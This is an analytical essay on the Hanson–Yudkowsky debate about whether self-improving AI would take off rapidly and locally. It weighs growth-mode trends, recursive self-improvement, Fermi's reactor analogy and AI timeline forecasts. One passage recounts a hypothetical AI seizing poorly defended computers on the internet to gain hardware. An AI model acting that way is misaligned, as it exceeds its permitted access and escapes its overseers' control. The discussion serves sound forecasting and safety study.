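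In his Overcoming Bias post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three reasons for the trend. The first is that each doubling of the economy has come to contain fewer generations. If a head start lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, first movers now have fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. With the doubling times from his growth model and 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about nine thousand generations among hunters and 36 among farmers. The recent world economy has doubled in 15 years, which is less than one generation. Machines could reverse this decline, because a program that takes an hour to copy could go through over three hundred generations in two weeks. Hanson said that this reason was sensitive to generation times.

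Hanson thought his other two reasons were more robust. The first is that people have become better at sharing information. Without sharing, a new insight can spread only if those who have it displace those who don't. The second is that people have come to depend on each other across larger areas. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained considerably on outsiders. He therefore expected only moderate inequality in the next transition.

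A reader replied that farming and industry were hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server, where outsiders would find it extremely difficult to reverse-engineer. This is a good objection to assuming the trend will continue. A neighbour can watch a farmer sow seeds, but someone using an AI over the internet sees only its answers. Ideas can still leak without the code, for instance when researchers change jobs, so secrecy may slow copying without stopping it.

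Hanson later argued that sharing causes growth as well as limiting inequality. In *A History Of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias, he traced the human transition to culture, the ability to copy others' behaviour reliably. He credited farming to long trade routes that carried seeds and domesticated animals, and industry to networks of specialists, beginning with farmers who ran small trials and reported the results to others. If he is right, the next jump is unlikely to start in a firm that shuts itself off. But early humans shared their innovations with other humans and gave almost nothing to other apes. A project running many copies of one AI could likewise share everything among those copies and nothing with outsiders.

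### Why chimpanzees got no share

Yudkowsky discussed the human case on 23 November 2008 in "Surprised by Brains", an imaginary conversation between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but never seen intelligence. The Believer thinks that the new "hominids", with their brains and language, will soon design complex machines far faster than evolution can. The Skeptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing such machines.

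The Skeptic then asks why chimpanzees shouldn't do the same, since they share 95% of their genome with hominids and so ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if they are worse at everything, both sides can gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, according to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth. He can't say why a few million years of separate evolution should make such a difference, but he suggests several possible causes, including some critical threshold in how minds work.

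The dialogue is meant to show that the Skeptic's arguments sound reasonable but turn out to be wrong. It works as a counterexample to the idea that close relatives, or parties who could in principle trade, will always share in the gains. It is much weaker as evidence about AI, because Yudkowsky chose a case whose outcome we already know. In the same conversation about Engelbart's team in 1968, the Skeptic would be right.

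Hanson replied that the chimpanzee case was special. Genes rarely cross between species, so once early humans evolved a better brain, it could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication, despite barriers of language and culture. He asked what would stop future innovations from spreading the same way.

Yudkowsky was shocked that Hanson would treat Engelbart's mouse as analogous to a larger prefrontal cortex. He expected an intelligence explosion to come mostly from improvements to the AI's own mental machinery, and people couldn't install its better cortical algorithm or faster neurons in their own brains. By the time technology made that possible, he thought, the AI could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch. He believed this would be true even if several AIs traded improvements with one another,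 which he considered unlikely.

This is a strong argument that people might be left behind, but it doesn't show that one AI would leave the other AIs behind. Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the others in a society with several AIs and perhaps brain emulations. He also asked why an AI with unfriendly values would use its discoveries for war instead of trade. The comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted with the post end with those questions, and the two men returned to trade between AI projects later in the debate.

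A reader at Overcoming Bias thought farming and industry were the wrong precedents because AI would replace brains themselves. He preferred to compare it with earlier genetic takeovers, in which one kind of replicator displaced another. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence Hanson's view of intelligence, as would examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

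Such evidence would make a sudden large lead more plausible, but whether the lead lasted would still depend on how easily rivals could copy the improvements behind it. Yudkowsky's point about differently built competitors suggests one reason copying might be hard, since an improvement made for one AI's design might be useless in another. Copying would be much easier if the projects used similar designs, because a better component from one AI might work in its rivals with little change.

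## Cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic: the case for a rapid local takeoff

Rivals can copy an improvement only after someone has made it. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to make improvements far faster than people do, because it could change the part of itself that does the improving. He first made this argument in a June 2008 post. In a November post he added five things that could make an AI's progress jump, which he called cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic. The ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky includes these posts and Hanson's objections.

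### Hitting small targets

If you took a car apart and joined the pieces at random, the result would almost certainly not move, because only a tiny share of the possible arrangements could carry anyone anywhere. Yudkowsky used this example to explain optimization power, which is greater the smaller the targets a process can hit. A planner aims at a small target among possible futures, and an inventor at one among possible designs. Natural selection also has optimization power, although no mind is involved, because it produces organisms vastly better at leaving descendants than a random heap of the same atoms.

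Yudkowsky then separated the thing being improved, which he called the object level, from whatever does the improving, which he called the meta level. A cat, on the object level, is far more complicated than the process that produced it, in which genes mutate, recombine and spread if their carriers breed. Over hundreds of millions of years animals changed enormously while this process hardly changed. Yudkowsky described the process as protected, like an interpreter that cannot be altered by the program it runs. He allowed a few exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sex, which changed how selection itself works. He thought any smart programmer would come up with ideas like these in the first ten minutes, yet biologists organise the whole history of life around them.

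Human brains are much better optimizers than other animals' brains or natural selection. A beaver can build a dam but can't work out how to build a beehive, and what a cat learns is lost when it dies. People can design almost anything and pass on what they learn through language and writing. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can produce one with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But people have not redesigned their own brains, which have the same main regions as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky thought even science had only a shallow effect on the brain. Scientific methods achieve a great deal because human brains carry them out, and teaching them to a chimpanzee would achieve almost nothing.

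An AI able to understand and rewrite its own code would have no protected level of this kind. The laws of physics would still be fixed, but they don't design anything. Yudkowsky used the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow to show why this should change the shape of progress. A graph of the distance covered is a straight line if the speed is constant, but an exponential curve if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered. He thought earlier progress had come from optimizers that stayed roughly constant, and that one that improved itself would likewise follow a different curve.

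He therefore objected to Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month or so, whatever the next big innovation was. If the innovation were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would double about every seven years. If it were an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and redesigned itself, he thought the doubling time should be far shorter than a month. Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over the possible innovations, and that he had never claimed the rate would be the same for each. Neither man had said that full machine intelligence would come next, so their forecasts did not yet contradict each other.

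Yudkowsky admitted that his reasoning was only an analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions. He also said that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being allowed to rewrite its brain.

### Fossils, farms and the meta level

Hanson called Yudkowsky's view "meta-level determinism" and tried to test it. As he understood it, the largest increases in growth should come from new kinds of optimizer, such as natural selection or brains with culture. Cells, sex, writing and science should produce the next largest, and all other innovations should matter less.

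The fossil record did not fit this ranking well. Hanson listed five dramatic events in it: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5 billion), single cells with nuclei (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction among such cells (1.1 billion) and animals with many cells (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five were in Yudkowsky's second group, and none were in the first. Human culture is barely noticeable next to these five events. Hanson granted that the fossil record is too poor for a strict test.

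Hanson had more confidence in the economic record. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each seemed to speed up growth by a similar factor, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the first speedup was by far the largest. Hanson also doubted the causes that Yudkowsky's account suggested. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought people began to farm when they finally knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. A scientific way of thinking had appeared in many times and places without being particularly useful, so he credited industry to networks of specialists instead.

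For the arrival of humans, Hanson's growth model compares output with brain size, which makes that part of the test weaker than it looks. His comparison of farming with industry is better evidence because it uses output for both, though neither was a new kind of optimizer.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought to derive such predictions, partly because he was not an economist and partly because better design is only loosely linked to visible growth. A new kind of wolf that spent 10% more energy and hunted 20% better would replace the old kind, but the same prey would then support fewer wolves. A better weapon may likewise spread everywhere without raising the population. He cared about how quickly better designs appear rather than how many copies of them exist. He expected sex to have made new adaptations replace old ones faster and to have raised the limit on how much genetic information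 selection can preserve against harmful mutations, though neither effect would necessarily be obvious in fossils.

He also broke the speed of optimization into three parts. The first is the slope, which is how many good improvements are within easy reach and how large they are. The second is resources, such as computing power or the number of animals in a population. The third is efficiency, which is how much search a process gets from its resources. Many large events in the history of life raised the slope without changing the optimizer. Specialised cells in animals, for instance, made a huge range of new body designs possible. Growth can even accelerate this way, since knowledge makes it easier to find more knowledge.

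Hanson and Yudkowsky then agreed that the impact of an innovation depends on much more than how "meta" it is. Yudkowsky thought improvements to the optimizer were rare in evolution because each had to help within a generation or two, however much it would have helped later. He claimed that past progress happened almost without recursion, and that adding recursion should make progress much faster.

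This answer keeps the fossil record from counting against Yudkowsky's theory, but it also means that the record does little to support it. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to history, he should connect them to some other data. Yudkowsky replied that he needed less data because he was only asking whether progress was likely to fall in the narrow range that would give a smooth takeoff, which he considered easier than estimating a doubling time. Even that question requires some idea of how well an AI would redesign itself, and as Hanson pointed out, being able to change one's own design doesn't mean knowing how to improve it.

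### One thing leading to another

Yudkowsky described three of his five sources of sudden progress in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* on 24 November 2008, and the other two the next day. He began with cascades, in which one improvement makes the next one possible.

Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. He guessed that modelling the minds of others helped our ancestors to model themselves, and that this led to language. Language made politics possible, politics rewarded those who could outwit others, and people then began to choose witty mates. He didn't insist on this order, which he said was hard to tell from fossils. But if something like this happened, a large gap could have opened between humans and chimpanzees without any increase in the pressure of natural selection. He compared it to falling up the stairs, where falling up one step makes you more likely to fall up the next.

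Farming, the other example, interested Hanson because growth rates rose about a hundredfold. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced ideas a hundred times as fast, especially before writing. He thought the later effects of farming mattered more. Settled farmers could trade regularly, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Surplus food supported cities and full-time specialists, and he suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject achieves more than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally.

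Hanson accepted that writing was part of the cascade but thought it an implausible main cause of faster growth. He found specialisation more promising, though still hard to see in the evidence. The two men were partly explaining different things, since Yudkowsky was interested in how quickly knowledge and designs accumulate and Hanson in how quickly the economy grows.

Cascades can turn steady effort into uneven results, so a period of slow progress in AI doesn't rule out a sudden jump. But we can't use them to predict when a jump will happen. Yudkowsky said that predicting which developments will cascade seems very difficult, and that he had only one case near the human level of ability, produced by a process very different from human engineering. Cascades can also be slow, as in the several thousand years between the first farms and the first writing.

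### Fermi's pile

A cycle is a cascade in which the same step repeats, with each round's output feeding the next. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The number k is the average number of further splits each split causes. Each chain of splits dies out if k is below 1, and the reaction keeps growing if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, his team began to withdraw the last rod, covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. Each time they pulled it out further, the reaction rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said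 that this time the reaction would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later.

The pile had reached a k of only 1.0006. Suppose two piles each start with a thousand splits, one with a k of 0.9994 and the other with a k of 1.0006. After ten thousand rounds, the first has two or three splits left and the second has about 400,000. Someone who assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been disastrously wrong.

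Yudkowsky thought one could similarly ask how many further improvements each improvement to an AI leads to on average. He noted that an AI differs from uranium because it can't make the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. It has to find a new one each time, so its progress would be less regular.

The analogy shows that a small change can turn a process that dies out into one that doesn't, but it is less helpful on speed. With a k of 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double, which took Fermi's pile two minutes because the rounds were so short. An AI with the same k that needed a day for each round of improvement would take more than three years to double. With a k of 1.5, it would take less than two days. The speed of a foom therefore depends on how short the rounds are and how far k is above 1, and the existence of a threshold doesn't guarantee short rounds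 or a high k.

While discussing cycles, Yudkowsky also claimed that economists treat better technology as arriving from outside the economy and don't ask where discoveries come from. He invited corrections. Hanson pointed out that economists do study the sources of innovation, and a reader named Jon mentioned the literature on endogenous growth, in which new ideas come from activity within the economy, such as research. Hanson recommended Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth*, about growth from new combinations of existing ideas. Yudkowsky withdrew his remark, but his broader argument still stood, because those studies drew on economies in which human brains stayed much the same.

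### Calculus and the ribosome

An insight, as Yudkowsky used the word, is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. Calculus is his clearest example. Newton used it to work out the effects of gravity, but people can also use it on unrelated problems.

To show how this differs from evolution, he imagined creatures that evolve arithmetic one piece at a time. They first evolve the ability to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive, so they never evolve it. A person who understands addition doesn't need the special cases.

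Evolution sometimes produces something like an insight. The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make a far wider range of proteins than the earliest cells with ribosomes were using, so many later adaptations became much easier to evolve. Yudkowsky thought human insights were still more powerful because a person can often apply one directly and get the answer with hardly any search. But an insight doesn't repeat like a nuclear reaction. Repeating the steps that led Newton to calculus wouldn't produce a calculus twice as powerful.

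Yudkowsky expected insight to matter at two points on the way to a foom. Programmers who understood something important about intelligence could suddenly gain an advantage over those who didn't. Later, the AI would suddenly improve when it became able to do AI theory.

Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope and probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. The large ones give a lasting advantage, while the small ones are useful only as long as the problems they solve remain relevant. This description is sensible, but it doesn't settle the argument, which depends on how quickly insights become rarer as their scope increases. If they become rarer slowly enough, a few large insights account for most progress, and a project that finds one could leap ahead. If they become rarer quickly, most progress comes from the many small ones, which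 favours large communities like those Hanson described in discussing Engelbart's tools.

Calculus is also an awkward example of a local lead. Leibniz developed it independently about ten years after Newton, and published first.

### The compiler and Eurisko

Recursion, in the strict sense Yudkowsky cared about, happens when an AI tries to redesign its own thinking. He gave two examples of programs that worked on themselves, and both stopped improving.

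The first is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A programmer could write the compiler in the language it compiles, run it on itself, then run the faster version on itself again. Usually only the first run gives a gain. The compiler changes how fast a program runs without changing what it does, so the faster compiler makes the same improvements in less time.

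Yudkowsky then considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has found every possible improvement. A faster version would find more of them. Suppose that the first round makes it 20% faster, and that the improvement it can find is proportional to how much searching it does. In the next round it does 20% more searching, so it finds another 4%, which is 20% of 20%. The next round adds 0.8%. The total rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, and it can never pass 25%:

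0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

In this series k is 0.2, because each gain is a fifth of the one before. If k were 1, every round would add another 20% and the total would grow without limit. If k were above 1, the gains would keep getting larger. Yudkowsky admitted that such a simple relationship between searching and improvement was unrealistic.

His second example is Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for good designs. Some of its heuristics proposed new ones, and it could apply these to any of its rules, including the ones that proposed new rules. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to one about cases close to the extremes. Eurisko worked on designing computer chips and fleets for the war game Traveller, where it became champion without having played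 a human before.

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and in one sense more recursive than either people or natural selection. But it stalled, even with Lenat helping to prune its heuristics, because its changes to itself were either blind or made by simple rules and didn't lead to enough further changes. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight. Hanson complained that he had ignored Lenat's own theory of the problem, which Hanson found quite plausible. That theory had led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to write down a huge body of everyday knowledge by hand.

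Eurisko had access to its own rules, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but it stalled because it wasn't good enough at improving them. The case for a foom therefore depends on whether an AI can become good enough at improving itself, and how suddenly. We can't tell from the compiler or Eurisko where that threshold lies.

Yudkowsky divided the causes of any achievement into five levels to show which changes he thought mattered most. Changes near the top of the table affect everything below them.

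| Level | In people | In an AI that can rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | Its programmers, and later the AI itself |
| Cognitive: the algorithms that do the thinking | Brain circuits whose workings people can't observe in themselves | Code that the AI can read and change |
| Metaknowledge: how to find things out | Science and mathematics | Science and mathematics |
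| Knowledge | How gravity works, or how much weight steel can bear | The same kinds of facts |
| Object level: particular problems | Building a bridge | Building a bridge, or designing a better memory for itself |

The last row contains the feedback he was interested in. Someone might ask an AI to solve an ordinary programming problem, such as finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and work on the next problem with a better memory. Solving a problem in the last row has then changed the second row, so the AI is doing what natural selection did for people.

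In the argument over Engelbart, Hanson challenged this scheme by asking why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. He thought any innovation that gave people control over something new could in principle speed up growth, though growth rates had very rarely risen. He later added that one can describe almost anything as either entirely new or another example of something familiar. The important question was how closely an AI changing its architecture would resemble earlier innovations.

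Yudkowsky thought the resemblance was too weak to rely on. He compared projecting old trends onto a self-modifying AI to predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere. He believed most of Hanson's examples were closer to buying one bond and spending the interest than to reinvesting the interest every year. He was right that rewriting one's own mind differs from inventing farming, but Hanson was also right that a new kind of feedback may turn out to be weak, as it was for the compiler.

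### Surprises, spare computers and the rest of the field

The last item on Yudkowsky's list, magic, means abilities that a forecaster can't foresee. Victorians predicting the future would have described flying machines and gigantic engines, and a few might have suggested space travel, but they would not have thought of nanotechnology. Their great-grandchildren did, with the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky expected that an AI smarter than any person would find larger shortcuts to improving itself than he could imagine.

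This is a good reason to be less certain about the limits of a very capable AI, but it gives us little reason to expect any particular speed. Surprises can also be obstacles, as Eurisko's stall presumably was for Lenat.

A week later, in "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky described extra hardware as a more concrete source of sudden progress. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, with planned improvements that would take it fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more legally. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, fifty years of work would take five. Each later improvement would also run on much more hardware, so it would be more likely to lead to others. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can start a chain reaction without any change in how neutrons behave. Our ancestors' brains took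 about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Most of this argument is about speed, and Yudkowsky acknowledged on 1 December that he hadn't yet dealt with locality. He still expected a local foom mainly because people couldn't install an AI's improvements in their own brains, but that leaves open whether other AIs could use them.

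The idea of a threshold does help his case. Two projects could look almost equal, like piles with 56 and 57 layers, while only one had begun to improve itself without help. But its lead would grow only until the other project crossed the threshold too. If capability doubled every three hours, as in Hanson's reading of the one-week scenario, a project that crossed a week later would be 56 doublings behind. If it doubled every month, the first project would be only about 18% ahead.

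## Past patterns or causal models: how to forecast something new

Yudkowsky argued from causes in his comparison with Fermi's pile, while Hanson argued from past events in his account of growth modes. They disagreed about which kind of argument to trust when nothing like the event has happened before. The question came up before the debate, at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates.

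In "The Weak Inside View" (18 November 2008), a chapter in his ebook with Hanson, Yudkowsky explained why he offered only rough predictions. If we can predict each part of a system precisely, we can calculate a result nobody has seen, as engineers did for the path of the first moon rocket. If a problem resembles many earlier ones, and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the record of those cases is a better guide than a detailed plan. He thought neither method would work for something with new causes. The best we could do then was think through the causes and draw rough conclusions only where one side had much more support. He called this a weak inside view. With it, we might conclude that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve.

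Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, by which the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every eighteen months. He accepted extending the graph from 2008 to 2015, but he objected when the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it well past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced the trend. If minds a million times faster took over their work, Yudkowsky expected faster progress, and he said he would be "downright indignant" if it turned out slower.

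He had already put this to Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004, as he recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs was what would keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky thought this was nutty, but it isn't obviously wrong. If each doubling takes more research than the last, the industry might need faster researchers to keep up its old pace. A change in what drives the trend is a good reason to distrust the graph, but to forecast the new pace we would also have to know how quickly chips become harder to improve.

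Yudkowsky wondered how the two methods had done when they had conflicted in the past, but he couldn't think of a case, so he had no track record to offer for the weak inside view.

### The first replicator

The next day Yudkowsky described an event that he thought no one could have predicted from earlier trends. For about nine billion years, stars and planets formed, but a star that burned longer than others didn't pass that trait on to new stars. Then a molecule, or perhaps a set of chemicals that helped each other form, began to make copies of itself.

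Yudkowsky supposed that a self-copying pattern had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming by accident, and that it then made ten billion copies. An object examined at random would then be ten billion times more likely to be one of these patterns, but the chance would still be only 10⁻²⁰. He thought the errors in copying mattered far more than the number of copies. Some errors produced better copiers, which made more copies with errors of their own, and so a search for better designs began. Replacing tons of these early copiers with a few modern cells would have reduced the total mass of life but moved evolution forward by billions of years.

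Hanson said he disagreed with nothing important in this account. It is a good example of a trend failing completely, but a weaker example of a causal model succeeding, because Yudkowsky doubted that he would have foreseen birds or people from watching the first replicator. He might have expected it to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop. It is also easy to choose the right example in hindsight, since we remember the process that took over the planet and have no list of those that fizzled out.

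### Hammers and abstractions

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson argued that all reasoning about the world uses abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. He therefore asked how well an abstraction suits its purpose, rather than choosing between superficial analogies and deep causes. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil, but to decide whether it would look good on a wall, we need its colour and texture. A mask with a similar texture is a useful comparison only for the second purpose. Hanson thought the abstractions of growth economics suited the creation of machine minds, and that they made the arrival of humans, farming and industry relevant precedents.

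Yudkowsky answered on 20 November by asking where the abstractions came from. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but would be awkward to carry. We notice this by imagining someone trying to pack the pin, which is reasoning about causes. He added that in every example Hanson had examined the hammer's own features and never learned anything about it by grouping it with other things.

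Yudkowsky also distinguished two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to notice that other people who drank it died. The other is to know how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles, and this way would work even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. He thought Hanson was using the first way with cases that were very different from each other. In his view, Hanson's argument consisted almost entirely of calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "singularities".

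Hanson replied that his list wasn't arbitrary. As he understood the foom scenario, a mostly self-contained system suddenly grows faster because of a stronger feedback loop, and its capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Economists had studied systems like this for decades, and thousands of researchers had tested the ideas involved. This is a reasonable answer, but it is a claim about causes. If feedback in an AI works differently from feedback in an economy, all that testing of economic ideas doesn't help much.

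Hanson had never claimed that forecasts should always follow the past record. In June 2008, in *Parsing The Parable* (Hanson, 2008), he called inside and outside views about equally valuable and said his own outside view was neither the only one nor the best. He was answering a parable by Yudkowsky in which Plato insists on the outside view, reasons that death is just like sleep, and concludes that our souls live on in the house of Hades.

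### Test near, apply far

Hanson also had a psychological reason to distrust new theories about the distant future. A 2008 article in Science by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reviewed evidence that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or social terms. Students, for instance, were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory if they expected the experiment to take place later. Hanson concluded that we are prone to imagine the future as a global conflict with a united, alien enemy, and to neglect the possibility of trillions of quirky creatures who mostly get along.

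Yudkowsky objected that a bias towards one story doesn't make its opposite true, especially when the opposite is also a detailed story. The research is also awkward for Hanson, who summarized it as showing that people rely too much on both trends and theories when they think about distant events, so it gives both men a reason to be less confident.

On 3 December Hanson turned this into a rule that we should test ideas on things we know well before applying them to things we don't. For example, if someone explains the empty regions between galaxies with a new kind of matter, we should first look for that matter nearby. Yudkowsky asked how the rule would have worked before human intelligence existed, when it would have limited observers to ideas that had already proved themselves. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. So the rule protects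 forecasters from bad theories but might also make them miss the rare event that matters most.

Yudkowsky's longer reply, "Underconstrained Abstractions", is the better argument against relying on tested theories. He pointed out that several theories can fit the same data equally well. In some models of economic growth, people create each new idea by combining three old ones. A hundred ideas give 161,700 possible combinations and a thousand give about 166 million, so there are soon far more ideas than people to explore them. But only this surplus of ideas affects the forecast, and any other theory with plenty of ideas would fit the data just as well.

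Moore's law has the same problem. Computing power could grow with time, with investment, or with the effort of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three theories fit the past data, so the graph can't show which is right. Their predictions differ only when the researchers themselves run on the latest chips.

Yudkowsky's theory has this weakness too. In the argument over fossils, he could explain fast and slow periods by adjusting slope, resources and efficiency, and a theory with that much freedom can fit almost any history.

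Hanson complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to believe theories that nobody else had tested. As an early and crude example of a better approach, he offered his 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which used a standard model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the paper didn't consider minds that think faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions a tested model could add before it no longer counted as tested. Hanson said that simple models normally treat labour as a single total, which already includes the number of workers and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many people don't achieve what the same people would in a hundred times as many years, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. Hanson then conceded that research might need a different formula.

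This was more useful than arguing about whether a theory was "vetted", because an economist could check the formula. But Hanson still wanted specialists in economic growth to judge which model had been better tested. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't necessarily trust their judgment, since they had studied only economies run by humans.

### Hockey sticks and lottery tickets

Start-ups often forecast sales that stay flat for a while and then shoot up, in the shape of a hockey stick. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson imagined a firm that examined many models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, demand grew either much slower than the interest rate, so that investors lost most of a million dollars, or much faster, so that they soon made billions. The firm concluded that it was a great investment even if the chance of fast growth was only 0.1%.

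Hanson mocked Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would either stall or "foom" (improve itself explosively). He argued that very few million-dollar investments return billions, however many possible models allow it. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no general law prevents such growth, and that most AIs wouldn't grow that way. Hanson agreed that some things grow explosively, but said that finding models in which this happens is little evidence that it will. He was right, but we can't use the record of start-ups to estimate how often an AI that redesigns itself would take off.

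On 9 December Yudkowsky defended his claim as an antiprediction, his term for a forecast that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to one small possibility. His example was a man who put his odds of winning the Australian lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. Telling that man he won't win may sound bold to him, but it is a safe forecast. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to justify calling the range from a week to a century a narrow window for a foom.

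The lottery example works because we know how the numbers are drawn and that every combination is equally likely. We have no such knowledge about the speed of a foom, and the probabilities depend on the scale we choose. If we spread probability evenly over powers of ten, from the shortest time physicists consider meaningful to the age of the universe, the range from a week to a century gets about 6%. If the scale runs from one second to a million years, that range gets over a quarter. If we instead spread probability evenly over the years up to a million, almost all of it falls beyond a century. Yudkowsky called his version "pretty naive", and choosing the scale is as much a matter of judgement as choosing which past events to compare.

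His other defence was that he had several reasons to expect a rapid takeoff and needed only one of them to be right. They included the large difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans, and the chance that an AI could suddenly get much more hardware. Having several reasons makes the forecast less fragile than one based on a single chain of reasoning. But the reasons aren't fully independent, since they would all be weaker if further improvements soon became very hard to find.

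### What a handful of cases can show

Hanson's record has the opposite problem, because his growth model has only three speed-ups, all of similar size. If the next one comes from the same source, each of the four is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so there is a one-half chance that the next falls outside the range of the first three. The closeness of the three numbers is therefore not enough to support the "remarkably precise" forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks.

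The choice of cases also matters. Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from the origin of life. Hanson put it at the start of a trend in which the first movers took a smaller share each time. Yudkowsky thought it was the only event comparable to AI that redesigns itself, and in that event the descendants of one replicator displaced all others. We can't determine from history which of them used it correctly.

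Hanson had warned in June that people usually reject an outside view by calling their own case exceptional, as investors did during the dot-com boom, and he told readers to expect such excuses about the next growth mode. Yudkowsky quoted the warning in a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. The warning is sensible when there are many similar cases, because most claims that a case is exceptional then turn out to be wrong. With three or four cases, we know much less about how often such claims are wrong.

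In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes being told that we have to use the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff. He thought this was backwards, because the method would work much better if we had seen many takeoffs. The term originally meant computing a probability from how often similar events had occurred. He found that people now used it for extending trends, deferring to experts, distrusting weird ideas and much else, and that these habits benefited from the original method's good reputation. He wanted people to call a comparison an analogy if it relied on only a few cases or on loose similarities.

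One reader agreed that "outside view" had overstated the strength of Hanson's argument about farming and industry, but kept using the term because they thought it still marked a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Another said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their predictions, and thought Kokotajlo should have asked people to be more specific instead of dropping the term. By Kokotajlo's standard, Hanson's growth record is a trend combined with an analogy. It may still be informative, but the success of forecasts based on hundreds of similar cases is not evidence for it.

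### How forecasts of AI have done

People have forecast the arrival of human-level AI from trends for decades, so we can check some of their forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second and that supercomputers would match this by about 2010. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his date for the computers was almost exactly right. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive with them.

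Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Yudkowsky compared Moravec's forecast to noticing that a brain runs on about 20 watts and expecting human-level AI as soon as a computer could get 20 watts. He also admitted that an AI forecast he made in 1999 had failed.

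Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation was needed to train an AI with human-level abilities, using comparisons with the brain and with evolution, and then worked out when someone could afford it. *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10% chance of "transformative" AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky thought such a forecast would come out too late, because people would find cheaper methods than the one she had assumed. He also warned that someone looking back from 2040 will probably find a trend on which everything happened on schedule, but that we can't tell now which trend it will be.

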